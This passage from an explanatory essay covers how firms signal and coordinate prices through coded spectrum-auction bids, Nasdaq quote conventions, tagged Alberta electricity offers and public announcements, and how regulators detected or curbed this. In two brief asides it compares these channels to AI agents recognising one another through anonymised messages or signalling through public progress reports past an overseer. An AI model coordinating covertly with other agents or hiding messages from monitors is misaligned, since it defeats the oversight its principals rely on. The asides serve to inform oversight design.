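Six companies started 32 of the 37 bouts, and most of them had a favourite method. Mercury PCS and Omnipoint each started eight and used codes in seven. NorthCoast started five without ever using a code, and won four. AT&T used a code in round 20 to drive Powertel out of Birmingham, Alabama, but its three later bouts contained none. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that AT&T had a lot to lose if the FCC noticed, which may be why it dropped the codes, the part of the signal that was easiest to search for, but kept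 making punishing bids.

### What the signalling was worth

The same six companies, out of 153 registered bidders, won 476 licences, or about 40 percent of the spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.50 per person in the licence area, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost exactly the same.

Part of the gap comes from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid $6.16 per person. The other non-signalling bidders paid $3.58, still well above $2.50. After controlling for Sprint and for features of each market, such as population, income and the number of early bidders, Cramton and Schwartz estimated prices on the D and E blocks of $3.06 for the signalling companies and $4.41 for the rest. With similar controls, the F block also showed a smaller gap, $1.23 against $1.47, but the evidence for it was weaker.

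A more direct method found almost no effect on revenue, although these differences look large. Cramton and Schwartz used markets without signalling to predict what the licences won after successful bouts should have cost. The predictions exceeded the actual prices by a total of $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. The winners paid only about $30 million for all of these licences, so even a large percentage discount would hardly have affected the auction's total. The punishments also raised revenue by about $5.5 million, since victims had to pay more to recover their licences.

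Most of this small direct loss came from bidding contests without a code. The Seattle licence alone accounted for more than half of the losses on licences that sold below their predicted price. AT&T won it after using bids in six Montana markets to punish a company called Touch, and those bids contained no market number.

Cramton and Schwartz think the direct method misses most of the harm. Companies retaliate where a rival is pushing the price up, so the licences with visible signalling are unusually contested. The threat of retaliation may also keep prices low on licences where nobody has to carry it out. They compare this to price wars, in which prices are low during the war but the fear of another one can keep them high for years.

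The argument is plausible, but it implies that the most successful signalling would leave no trace in the markets where it worked. The evidence for such signalling is then the lower prices that the six companies paid overall, which could have other causes. The controls cover features of the markets but few features of the bidders. AT&T won 223 of the 476 licences but started only four of the bouts, and it may have got good prices because it was large, patient or flexible about what it bought. Cramton and Schwartz conclude only that indirect losses are likely.

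They also allow that the apparent signalling may be coincidental. For Mercury, at least, that possibility disappeared when its rival complained.

### The penalty against Mercury

Mercury was competing with High Plains Wireless for the F licence in Lubbock, Texas (market 264). High Plains also held the high bid in Amarillo (market 13). In round 117, after a third bidder had dropped out, Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock. It used the last three digits, Amarillo's market number, to threaten a bid there if High Plains kept bidding for Lubbock. High Plains did, so in round 121 Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, this time using Lubbock's number as the last three digits. The FCC called this two-way use of market numbers "reflexive" bidding.

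High Plains recovered Amarillo and bid for Lubbock again, and Mercury repeated the attack in round 125. After Mercury bid $2,326,013 for Lubbock in round 127, High Plains gave up. It later bought a different Lubbock licence for $2.38 million without the F block's discounts and loans. From this price, Cramton and Schwartz estimate that High Plains would have been willing to bid about twice that amount for the F licence.

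On November 26, 1996, with the auction still running, High Plains asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury. High Plains was the target of the coded threat, so it could read the code and had a reason to report it, and nobody needed a statistical search to find it. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (1997), the agency passed the complaint to the Department of Justice. On December 20 it also sent all bidders in the auction a notice that described the allegation and invited them to check that they were following the anti-collusion rule. Mercury's reflexive bids stopped after that.

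Mercury admitted using the numbers but argued that this was common practice and broke no rule. According to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, Mercury named several other bidders, including Omnipoint, and argued that FCC staff could not have missed the practice in earlier auctions. Taylor Simmons, an auction analyst, agreed that such bids had been normal. He added that some companies ended their bids with three digits they considered lucky, so a repeated ending was not always a message.

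In October 1997 the FCC proposed a $650,000 penalty in *Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997). The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) explains that this was $50,000 for each of 13 coded signals. The FCC's rule banned bidders from "disclosing in any manner" their bids or bidding strategies to one another, so it didn't have to prove an agreement. A week later it released the nine licences it had been withholding from Mercury, including the one for Lubbock. It reasoned that Mercury had been open about what it did and had apparently believed that the rule allowed it.

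In 1998 the FCC cancelled the penalty because it decided that Mercury had no fair warning that the rule covered coded bids. The agency's own statements made the penalty hard to defend. As late as September 1997, it described the complaint about such bids in a notice in the Federal Register (1997) and said it had "reached no determination" on the matter.

High Plains went to court to have the Lubbock licence taken away from Mercury and lost in January 2002. Everyone involved understood the code, and the executive who planned Mercury's bidding had by then admitted to investigators that the company used the numbers to threaten other bidders. The D.C. Circuit thought the FCC's rule probably prohibited this, since a coded bid discloses a bidding strategy. But the rule didn't mention that kind of message, and before the auction nobody had asked whether a bid could break it, so the FCC could reasonably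 decide that the rule was unclear and decline to punish Mercury.

The FCC had a simpler case against US West that did not involve the Rochester bids. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (1998) proposed a $1.2 million penalty because US West had discussed its bidding with a competitor. RCR Wireless' *FCC Fines U S West, Western Wireless for PCS Bidding Talk* reported that a US West executive had left Western Wireless a voice message revealing that US West was not interested in Olympia, Washington, although it was bidding there. Western Wireless then stopped bidding for that market. The FCC saw this one plain-language message as evidence of a specific intent to break the rule, and it led to a proposed penalty almost twice that for 13 coded messages.

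### The Justice Department's three cases

The Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding under the Sherman Act on November 10, 1998. The Act requires proof of an agreement, so the department had to argue that a rival had accepted each coded offer. Most of the evidence it described came from the bids.

The clearest acceptance came in the 21st Century case. The company had held Indianapolis, market 204, since round 85. Mercury first bid there in round 120 and bid again in round 122. In round 123, 21st Century bid $3,990,204 for Baton Rouge and $1,650,204 for Biloxi, two markets that Mercury held and 21st Century had never bid on.

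Mercury took Baton Rouge and Biloxi back in the next round with bids of $4,389,204 and $1,815,204. Both ended in 204, the number for Indianapolis, which the Department of Justice took as confirmation that Mercury understood the link. Mercury never bid on Indianapolis again, and 21st Century stopped bidding on Baton Rouge and Biloxi. Mercury's reply was in the public record, whereas investigators in the airline case had needed an employee's note to show that the recipient understood a signal.

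Omnipoint's exchange with NextWave was subtler. Omnipoint wanted Toledo, market 444. In round 170 it outbid NextWave there and also bid $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury, then withdrew those two bids in the same round. Withdrawing them let Omnipoint get NextWave's attention without forcing NextWave to beat them. In round 171 Omnipoint bid $1,000 less for each of the two markets, again ending in 444, while NextWave bid slightly more and won both. Both companies then stopped, leaving NextWave with Lancaster and Salisbury and Omnipoint with Toledo.

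The claim that Mercury and High Plains had an agreement is harder to accept. The department argued that High Plains accepted Mercury's offer by giving up Lubbock, after which Mercury left Amarillo alone. But High Plains also asked the FCC to throw Mercury out of the auction, so its retreat looks at least as much like giving in to a threat as joining a deal. No court ruled on the question, because all three companies settled on the day the department sued.

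The companies admitted no wrongdoing in the settlements, which were to last ten years. The settlements barred each company from putting any number, letter or code in a bid price that identified a licence or linked one licence to another. Each company also had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer. The department could have sought damages because the US Treasury had received less money for the licences, but it decided that a trial would be too costly and risky. The settlements bound only three bidders, and in later auctions the FCC stopped the rest from choosing the digits in their bids.

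### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

An investigator can point to the code in a coded bid, whereas the evidence on Nasdaq was that dealers almost never quoted certain prices.

Nasdaq dealers, called market makers, buy shares at one price (the bid), sell them at a higher one (the ask), and earn the difference (the spread). In the early 1990s they quoted prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Suppose the best bid for a share is $20 and the best ask is $20¼. A dealer who wants more business can offer to sell at $20⅛, which halves the spread. But if no dealer uses odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞), the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who buys and then sells 1,000 shares then loses $250 to the spread instead of $125.

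Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. Odd eighths were almost completely absent from the quotes for 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus. If dealers had used all eight fractions equally, half of the quotes would have been odd. The two economists found the pattern by chance, according to Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, and had not set out to investigate a cartel.

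Like each airline fare, each quote was valid on its own, and a long run of even eighths might have seemed natural for a single stock. The pattern became striking only when someone counted the fractions across many stocks and dealers.

A convention like this is fragile, because any dealer can attract orders by quoting an odd eighth. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that Nasdaq helped sustain it by publishing each dealer's name with their quotes. Other dealers could then harass anyone who narrowed the spread, or refuse to trade with them. If so, dealers should use odd fractions more when they can quote anonymously. Simaan and colleagues found evidence consistent with this after new trading systems allowed anonymous quotes.

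Christie and Schultz found that two innocent explanations could not account for the missing eighths. One was that traders may prefer round prices because it takes less time to bargain over a few possible prices than over many, as the economist Lawrence Harris had suggested in 1991. The other was differences in trading activity.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, a later study with nearly the same title, proposes preference trading instead. A broker sends customers' orders to a chosen dealer even when another dealer is quoting a better price, usually because the chosen dealer promises to match that price. Dealers gain little from improving their quotes if the orders go elsewhere, so spreads can stay wide without any understanding between dealers. The study found that economic characteristics of the stocks explained which ones lacked odd-eighth quotes, and that the pattern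 was stable over time.

Stability in dealers' quotes is hard to reconcile with what happened in May 1994. Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on May 26 and 27. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) report in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen and other leading stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths on May 27. Spreads fell by nearly half, and Apple followed on the next trading day. The paper's analysis of individual quotes for Apple and Microsoft found that virtually all dealers had changed together.

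The timing counts heavily against explanations based on costs or on the stocks themselves, because a newspaper article doesn't change the cost of dealing in Apple shares. But it doesn't quite prove an agreement, since dealers who had followed a lawful habit might also drop it once the press called it collusion. And once a few dealers narrowed their quotes, the rest had a competitive reason to match them, which could partly explain why the dealers moved together.

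Sudden changes also happened without such publicity. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) examined 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Many of these switches took no more than a day and came with large changes in spreads. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) also examined the link between missing eighths and wide spreads. Barclay was a paid consultant to the investors who were suing the dealers.

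The quote data could show that dealers behaved alike but not why. Much of the explanation came from recordings of their telephone calls. The Department of Justice listened to thousands of hours of these recordings before it sued 24 large Nasdaq firms in July 1996. It alleged that dealers shared a rule of quoting a stock only in quarters of a dollar if its spread was three-quarters of a dollar or more. In some calls, dealers complained to others who had broken the rule and pressed them to follow it again. According to the finance newsletter Capital Gains, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, also concluded that dealers had colluded to keep spreads wide.

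The firms settled with the department without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to have staff listen to a sample of their dealers' future calls. This could reveal the convention because dealers enforced it in plain words.

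## Identity tags in Alberta's anonymised electricity offers

Nasdaq dealers seem to have used odd fractions more once they could quote anonymously, which suggests that hiding names can weaken a convention. In Alberta, Canada, the electricity market operator already left names off the offers it published every hour. Some companies' offers were still easy to recognise from distinctive patterns in the last two digits of their prices or the gaps between prices. The province's market regulator called offering in such patterns "tagging".

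### The hourly auction

Alberta's power companies sell electricity through a separate auction for each hour. *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) describes the rules. By noon the day before, each company must offer all its available capacity. It can divide each generating unit's output into up to seven blocks, each with its own price between $0 and $999.99 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The Alberta Electric System Operator, which runs the auction, calls on the cheapest blocks first and stops when supply meets demand. The last block it needs sets the market price, and every unit that runs is paid the average market price over the hour.

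A company can therefore gain by offering some of its power at a price that is too high to sell. Suppose it has 1,000 MWh and the market price is $50. If it raises the price of 300 MWh to $900, the operator has to buy a rival's $400 block instead, which raises the market price to $400. The company sells 700 MWh but earns $280,000 instead of $50,000. Its rivals do even better because they get $400 without holding anything back, so each company would prefer that another one hold back power.

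Alberta explicitly let companies do this on their own, because they had to recover the cost of building power stations from the market price, but it did not let them coordinate with rivals. The temptation to coordinate was considerable, since five companies owned about three quarters of non-wind capacity in 2010. TransCanada was the largest, with 21 percent.

### Why a response took four hours

From July 2000 to May 2017, the operator published the Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after each hour ended. The report listed the price and size of every block that companies had offered for that hour, without the names of the companies or their generating units. The operator released the names sixty days later.

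Companies could change their prices for any hour until two hours before it began. For example, the offers for 5 to 6 a.m. appeared at about 6:10. By then it was too late to change prices for the hours starting at 6, 7 and 8, because even the 8 o'clock hour was only 110 minutes away. The first hour for which a company could use the new information was 9 to 10 a.m., four hours after the hour those offers covered.

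This delay helps researchers work out whether companies are responding to each other's published offers. If two companies change their offers within an hour or two of each other, the hourly report can't be the reason, and they are probably both reacting to something like a power station failure. A change four hours later could be a response to the report.

### TransCanada's daily endings

From May 2010 to August 2013, the cents in TransCanada's prices followed a seven-day cycle that restarted on the first of each month.

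| Day of the month | Price endings in cents |
|---|---|
| 1, 8, 15, 22, 29 | 06, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51, 60 |
| 2, 9, 16, 23, 30 | 07, 16, 25, 34, 43, 52, 61 |
| 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 | 08, 17, 26, 35, 44, 53, 62 |
| 4, 11, 18, 25 | 09, 18, 27, 36, 45, 54, 63 |
| 5, 12, 19, 26 | 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73 |
| 6, 13, 20, 27 | 29, 38, 47, 56, 65, 74, 83 |
| 7, 14, 21, 28 | 39, 48, 57, 66, 75, 84, 93 |

The 11th of the month, for example, is the fourth day of a cycle. The endings start at 6 cents on the first day, and the starting point rises by a cent a day, so on the fourth day they start at 9 cents. Adding 9 cents at a time gives 18, 27, 36, 45, 54 and 63. An offer of $450.27 therefore fits the pattern that day, but $450.28 doesn't. From the fifth day, the starting point rises by 10 cents a day instead.

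Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5 percent of TransCanada's offers above $100 fitted this pattern. Only seven of the hundred possible cents endings fit on a given day, so random endings would fit about 7 percent of the time. The cents would also have made almost no difference to which power stations ran.

Finding the rule required sorting the offers by date, which showed that each day had its own seven endings. A simple count of endings would not have revealed it, because the cycle uses 49 different endings and TransCanada's most common one, 51, appeared on only 4.5 percent of its high-priced offers. The cycle also never uses 00 or 99, which were among the most common endings at other companies.

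TransCanada used the pattern in nearly all hours, and Brown and colleagues found no significant link to demand or other market conditions, so rivals can't have learned much from it about any particular hour. It resembles the 011 that NorthCoast put at the end of its spectrum bids, except that NorthCoast's name was already on those bids. In Alberta, the operator had deliberately left names off the offers, so a signature showed rivals whose offers they were seeing.

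The pattern's timing suggests a link to the regulator's publications. It began shortly after April 2010, when the regulator published its view that companies could lawfully use market power if they acted on their own. It ended around August 7, 2013, when the regulator published its concerns about the hourly report, and had not returned by the end of 2016.

An ending that depends on the date could have an innocent purpose, such as helping a company's staff check that they have filed the right day's offers. A company with such a harmless habit might still drop it once a regulator raised concerns about signalling. But the regulator's report did not describe the patterns it had found, so TransCanada either realised that the allegation applied to it or learned of the concern in some other way.

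### Capital Power's one-dollar steps

Another large company, Capital Power, sometimes offered a run of blocks priced exactly a dollar apart. For the hour from 1 to 2 p.m. on February 19, 2013, it offered seven blocks from two large coal units, totalling 403 MWh, at prices from $936 to $942. In its original offers the day before, it had priced six of the seven blocks below $30.

Brown and colleagues define the pattern as at least four blocks priced in one-dollar steps. It appeared in 10 percent of hours between November 2011 and June 2013, so Capital Power used it much more selectively than TransCanada used its endings. It is therefore more likely to have carried a message about what the company was doing at the time.

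Capital Power offered power at much higher prices when the pattern appeared. In peak hours, it offered about 45 percent of its power below $800 when the pattern was present, compared with more than 75 percent when it was absent. The market price in peak hours was also 6 percent higher on average when the pattern was present, and 44 percent higher when the pattern involved large coal units.

These differences don't show that the pattern raised prices. It typically appeared when Capital Power moved several large units from low prices to high ones, so it would partly coincide with high prices even if the pattern itself had no effect. Demand also tended to be higher on those days. And someone repricing seven blocks at once needs seven numbers, and one-dollar steps are an easy way to choose them.

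Capital Power's pattern remained fairly common until July 2014, almost a year after the regulator's report, even though the publicity had apparently ended TransCanada's cycle.

### How well rivals could recognise an offer

Brown and colleagues calculated how often a rival would have been right if it had attributed every block fitting a company's pattern to that company. They counted only offers above $100 and excluded the rival's own offers, which it would already know.

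| Rival making the guess | Right about TransCanada | Right about Capital Power |
|---|---|---|
| ATCO | 87% | 80% |
| TransCanada | – | 34% |
| Capital Power | 82% | – |
| ENMAX | 84% | 36% |
| TransAlta | 85% | 34% |

The absence of TransCanada's pattern was even more informative, since only about 2 percent of the blocks that didn't fit came from TransCanada.

Most rivals had trouble reading Capital Power's pattern because ATCO often offered power at whole-dollar prices within a dollar of Capital Power's. They could easily mistake ATCO's blocks for part of the pattern. ATCO knew which blocks were its own, so it could read the pattern far better than other rivals could.

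These figures apply only if the rival already knew the rule. It could have learned the rule without any contact with the company, because the operator released the names after sixty days. An analyst could look for patterns in the older, named offers, use those patterns to guess the names in the latest anonymous list, and check the guesses two months later.

Some companies could be recognised from simple features of their offers, such as prices and block sizes. TransAlta used just three prices, $999.24, $999.92 and $999.99, for 59 percent of its offers above $100, and it made more than 99 percent of all offers at two of those prices. Capital Power offered 92 percent of the high-priced blocks of exactly 51 MWh, and TransAlta offered every block of 230 or 270 MWh.

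Much of this may have been unintentional. Brown and colleagues point out that a 43-megawatt generating unit will naturally produce many offers of 43 MWh. Companies may therefore have been able to identify one another even if nobody tried to send a signal. An overseer who removes the names from AI agents' messages could have the same problem if the agents have recognisable habits.

### Whether rivals reacted

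Companies could recognise one another, and Brown and colleagues tested whether they used this information. They had data from the regulator that gave both the original and the final version of each offer, so they could set aside price changes that a company had already planned by noon the day before.

They looked for hours in which a company's rivals had unexpectedly moved more than 100 MWh above or below $100, then counted the hours until the company unexpectedly moved more than 10 MWh of its own. For all five large companies, the most common gap was one hour, which is too short for the hourly report to be the cause. For ATCO and Capital Power, the second most common gap was four hours. TransCanada had a peak at three hours, which fits a response to other public information, such as the market price.

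The four-hour reaction remained after Brown and colleagues controlled for the time of day, import capacity, unexpected changes in demand and wind, and each company's own recent moves. ATCO made an unexpected move in 12.1 percent of peak hours, and a large move by its rivals four hours earlier raised the chance of one by 2.5 percentage points. Capital Power made an unexpected move in 6.2 percent of peak hours, and a large move by its rivals four hours earlier raised the chance by 2.2 points. This is fairly good evidence that both companies used the hourly report.

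The evidence that the companies knew whose offers they were reading is weaker. Capital Power reacted clearly four hours after moves by ATCO or TransCanada, and not detectably after moves by other companies. But the two reactions may still be about the same size, even though only one was clear. Brown and colleagues tested all the differences together and found them statistically significant only for ATCO, and only barely. For Capital Power, differences that large would arise by chance about one time in three.

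Prices gave somewhat better evidence. When a company moved power above $100, the price it chose tended to be 14 to 18 cents higher for each $1 increase in the 25th percentile of its rivals' high-priced offers from four hours before. ATCO followed TransCanada's prices in particular, but this link disappeared in several alternative versions of the analysis. TransCanada followed Capital Power's prices, and that link remained in the alternative versions.

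TransCanada responded specifically to Capital Power, which is a little odd because the one-dollar steps would have led it to the right company only a third of the time. It may instead have relied on block sizes or watched the output of individual generating units, which the operator published by name in real time. Brown and colleagues accept that such public information could explain part of the difference in how companies treated their rivals.

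If the one-dollar steps were a message, ATCO and TransCanada should have behaved differently after seeing them. Neither firm was more likely to move power above or below $100, but TransCanada's new high prices were about $30 lower on average when the steps had appeared four hours earlier. ATCO lowered its prices in response to larger offers from Capital Power only when the steps were present, which would make sense if ATCO needed the steps to identify Capital Power's offers.

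Under the regulator's theory, companies could answer an invitation to raise prices by cutting their own. One company would price a large amount of power near the top of the range, and the others would then offer theirs just below it. The first company would make the sacrifice, and the others would sell at a high price. This makes coordination hard to prove, because a company that simply noticed the expensive block and wanted to undercut it would do the same thing.

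The data also don't show exactly when a company changed an offer, only that it did so after noon the day before. In some apparent four-hour reactions, the company may therefore have changed its offer before it could have seen the relevant report.

Members of the same research group have since used machine learning to study what companies do with market data. In *Evaluating the Role of Information Disclosure on Bidding Behavior*, Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2024) study the real-time information that companies use when they bid. In *Wholesale Price Prediction*, Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025) examine how far the anonymous offers helped companies predict prices. This kind of work can show that a rival's offers were useful to a company, but that doesn't establish that the rival meant them as a message, because a company can learn a lot from a competitor that isn't trying to communicate.

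### The dispute over publication

Alberta's regulator, the Market Surveillance Administrator, had hired a consultancy, CRA (2011), to examine how likely coordination was in the province's electricity market and how the published data might affect it. In its August 2013 report, the regulator alleged that the large companies had used the Historical Trading Report to achieve "sharply higher wholesale market prices". It gave as examples ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 on which it claimed companies had tagged their offers.

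The regulator wanted the operator to publish only the total power offered within set price bands. Rivals would still have seen roughly how much power was on offer at high prices, but not the cents or the one-dollar steps.

The companies opposed the change, and the operator was unconvinced. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, the operator called the effect "miniscule" in the long run. The Market Surveillance Administrator's *Historical Trading Report* (2014), a notice to companies in the market, said the operator had consulted an independent expert and still believed it was meeting its legal obligations. The operator kept publishing the offers, and in December 2015 the regulator asked the Alberta Utilities Commission to hold a hearing.

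By then the regulator had changed its emphasis. Its main submission did not mention tagging, and most of the argument was about whether the hourly report helped each company raise prices on its own. Suppose a company sees from the report that its rivals have offered nothing between $60 and $850. If it expects the same gap four hours later and high enough demand, it can raise a block from $60 to $849 and still expect to sell it. It doesn't need to know who offered the power at $850, and nobody has to send a signal.

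An economist working for ENMAX, one of the five large companies, complained that the regulator mentioned coordination "only in passing" and never explained why the hourly report made it more likely. This seems a fair criticism of the regulator's case, but it doesn't explain TransCanada's endings.

Most of the numerical evidence compared actual prices with the prices that would have resulted if companies had kept their original offers. Brown and colleagues object that companies would have made different offers if they had known they couldn't adjust them later in response to new information. A later study, *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power* by Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas (2021), also focuses on how publication affected companies' power to raise prices on their own.

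In May 2017 a majority of the commission decided that, in certain market conditions, the hourly report had helped companies exercise market power and led to uncompetitive prices. It accepted that companies could use the data for signalling, but found that the evidence did not show coordination "in any specific instance". It ordered the operator to stop publishing the report, and the operator did so that month.

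The commission could close the channel without deciding whether anyone had used it to communicate. The US Justice Department had done something similar when it brought a charge against the design of the airline fare database. The drawback in Alberta is that nobody had to establish what TransCanada's endings were for.

### Whether companies gave up profit

Investigators can look for coordination without reading any signals by checking whether a company could have earned more by acting alone. A company that knowingly passes up profit today may expect its rivals to hold back too, or fear that they will punish it for taking that profit.

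Frank Wolak, an economist whose report the operator submitted, had studied several companies' offers and concluded that they were consistent with each company maximising its own profit. Brown and colleagues reply that this would not rule out communication. Suppose two companies would both gain if either one held back some power. If the first holds back, the second does best by selling everything, and if the second sells everything, the first does best by holding back. The same is true with the roles reversed. A signal could settle which company holds back, and each would then be maximising its own profit given what the other was doing.

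Unlike Wolak, Brown and Eckert (2019) found in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* that the companies with distinctive patterns could have increased their expected profits by changing their own offers while their rivals' offers stayed the same. For one company, the missed profit was larger on days when certain patterns appeared. Brown and Eckert interpret this as support for the allegations.

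In *The Impact of Information and Pricing Patterns on Coordinated Behavior*, Brown and Eckert simulated each company's expected profit on days with and without tagging, allowing for uncertainty about demand and wind. They then repeated the calculation with the company's offers shifted up or down.

Companies can also miss profits because they are cautious or make mistakes. Comparing the two kinds of day helps, because a company that is always cautious should miss profits on both. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a pricing mistake can cost much more when demand is high, which is when Capital Power's pattern tended to appear. Capital Power was presumably the company whose missed profit varied, since TransCanada used its pattern almost all the time.

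## Signals in public announcements

A company that addresses its rivals publicly in ordinary language may leave a regulator nothing odd to point to, unlike the companies in Alberta, whose offers did contain something odd. On an earnings call, for example, executives present quarterly results and take questions from the analysts who advise investors, and rivals can listen in. On one of these calls in 2008, Jake Brace, United's chief financial officer, said that the industry couldn't recover its higher fuel costs without a cut in supply, and that "we must shrink capacity". The US District Court for the District of Columbia later quoted the remark in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2023), a ruling on whether airlines had conspired. "We" could have meant United or all the airlines, and either meaning would have interested both investors and rivals such as Delta.

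An airline's public statement that it plans to cut seats is harder to judge than a code, because everything about it is open except perhaps its intended audience. Customers never saw the designators on airline fares, and the number 378 in bids for a licence in Waterloo had nothing to do with the licence's value, so both looked suspicious as soon as someone noticed them. But a planned cut in seats affects an airline's profits, so investors have good reason to ask about it. US securities rules also restrict companies from giving important information privately to selected investors or analysts, so an executive who wants to reassure shareholders often has to do it where competitors can hear.

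An overseer can still check whether a statement contains details that only a rival would need, and whether companies later behaved in a way that makes sense only if they took one another's statements as messages. An overseer of AI agents would need similar checks if an agent posted progress reports for its human user where other companies' agents could read them.

### Offers with conditions attached

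Valassis, an American company, printed the coupon booklets that come with Sunday newspapers. Its one serious competitor was News America, and the two had been fighting a price war. According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2006 complaint, Valassis's chief executive used an earnings call in July 2004 to describe how the war could end. Valassis would give up its goal of winning back half the market. It would quote News America's customers at least $6 per thousand booklets for a full page, well above the price-war level, but would fight to keep its own customers. It would then watch how News America responded, and would go back to cutting prices if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers.

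The FTC alleged that Valassis knew News America would be listening and had no legitimate business reason to disclose so much. If the chief executive had said only that he expected prices to recover, investors would have learned most of what they needed, but News America wouldn't have known which customers to leave alone or what would restart the price war.

The FTC called the statement an invitation to collude and did not allege that News America had accepted it. Without an acceptance there is no agreement, so the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies doesn't apply. The FTC relied instead on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and can cover an offer that nobody accepts. The FTC therefore avoided the problem the Justice Department had with High Plains, whose withdrawal from Lubbock could be read as giving up just as easily as agreeing to a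 deal.

The FTC brought a similar case in 2010 against U-Haul, a truck rental company. Its complaint described private approaches as well as a public one. In 2006, U-Haul's chief executive, Edward Shoen, told regional managers to raise their rates and make sure that Budget, a competitor, knew about it. On an earnings call in February 2008, he said that U-Haul had raised its rates and Budget had not followed. He said that U-Haul would wait a while longer and then bring its rates back down, and that a gap of 3 to 5 percent between the two companies' rates was acceptable.

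A shareholder has little use for that last figure, but Budget could use it to work out how far it could undercut U-Haul without provoking a response. Shoen's instructions to his managers also gave the FTC evidence of his intent that didn't depend on interpreting the call.

Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether a public statement to investors can violate Section 5. The settlement orders barred the companies from inviting competitors to collude but let them keep making the disclosures that securities law requires.

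Content monitoring could have caught both statements, since a reader who knew the industry would have noticed terms, a way of checking compliance and a threat. But an executive who has read the two complaints can easily leave those details out.

### Container shipping's rounds of announcements

The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) concerned fourteen container shipping companies that regularly announced "general rate increases" on their websites and in the press between 2009 and 2015. Each announcement gave a route, a date and an increase in dollars per standard container, with no threats or conditions.

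The announcements came in rounds, usually three to five weeks before the increase was due. On September 26, 2012, for example, the Hong Kong carrier OOCL announced a $525 increase on routes from the Far East to Europe, starting on November 1. Another carrier announced $505 the same day. Twelve more followed over the next month, all with the same starting date. Eight of the fourteen chose $500, and none went above $550. In other rounds, some carriers postponed or changed their increases, possibly to match their competitors'.

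Like the airlines' first ticket dates, the announcements let a carrier propose an increase and withdraw it without losing a customer.

The carriers replied that announcements were an efficient way to inform customers, especially new ones. The European Commission doubted this. A customer who read that prices would rise by $500 still didn't know the total price, so it couldn't compare carriers, and it couldn't rely on the increase happening. The announcements also didn't look like advertising, because the carriers never announced a price cut in those seven years, even though prices were frequently falling.

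Falling prices also suggest that many of the increases didn't last. Carriers announced seven to twelve rounds of increases a year, typically proposing several hundred dollars each time, so prices would have soared if every increase had held. The Commission's theory required only that the announcements might help carriers raise prices, at least temporarily. The Commission treated the practice as a possible restriction "by object", meaning conduct harmful enough by nature that a regulator doesn't have to prove its effects.

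Until then, European law had been fairly permissive about public announcements. In the 1993 wood pulp case, the European Court of Justice held that producers' price announcements to their customers did not in themselves reduce each producer's uncertainty about what its rivals would do. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) calls the container case a significant departure from that ruling. The Commission accepted that a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally lawful, but argued that this may change when competitors respond with their own, as thirteen carriers did after OOCL's announcement.

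The Commission never had to prove this. The carriers denied the practice and disputed the legal analysis, but they offered commitments that became binding for three years from December 2016. The Commission did not find that anyone had broken the law. One customer objected that the real problem was an agreement between the carriers on price changes, and the Commission answered that it had found no evidence of such an agreement.

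| What the carriers promised | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| To stop announcing only the amount or percentage of a change | A bare increase told customers little about what they would pay |
| To include the five main charges in any price they chose to announce | These made up about 90 percent of the total, so customers could compare carriers |
| To state the services and the period that the price covered | Customers would know when and where it applied |
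| To announce a price no more than 31 days ahead | Customers weren't booking earlier, but competitors could use the information |
| To treat the announced price as a maximum | Customers could rely on it, and carriers could still charge less |

The promises did not cover negotiations with individual customers or messages to customers who already had a rate agreement.

The 31-day limit changed little by itself, since most of the old announcements had come three to five weeks ahead. The maximum price mattered more, but it only stopped a carrier from announcing a low price and then charging more. A carrier could still announce a high price, wait for its competitors, and lower it if they didn't follow. A shippers' association warned that carriers might still coordinate this way, and noted that published prices were already far above actual ones. The Commission thought such coordination unlikely,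 partly because most carriers didn't publish full prices and had no obvious reason to start.

This remedy is weaker than the one in the airline fare case, where an airline could propose a higher fare only by offering tickets at that price. The container carriers could still announce a future price without risking sales, but the announcement now had to be useful to customers.

Carriers could also still signal their plans on earnings calls, because the commitments exempted financial information. The exemption appears in the text that the carrier Hamburg Süd signed, which the European Commission published. Without it, a carrier might have been unable to answer an analyst's question about next quarter's revenue.

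### "Capacity discipline" on airline earnings calls

The 1994 decree similarly left US airlines free to make general statements about future fares. About fifteen years later, airline executives were regularly promising investors "capacity discipline", a phrase that doesn't specify a route, date or fare.

Capacity is the supply of seats, usually measured in seats multiplied by miles flown. If airlines add seats faster than demand grows, fares fall. Capacity discipline means limiting growth in capacity. An airline that does this alone may just lose passengers to its competitors, so the policy works much better if they do it too.

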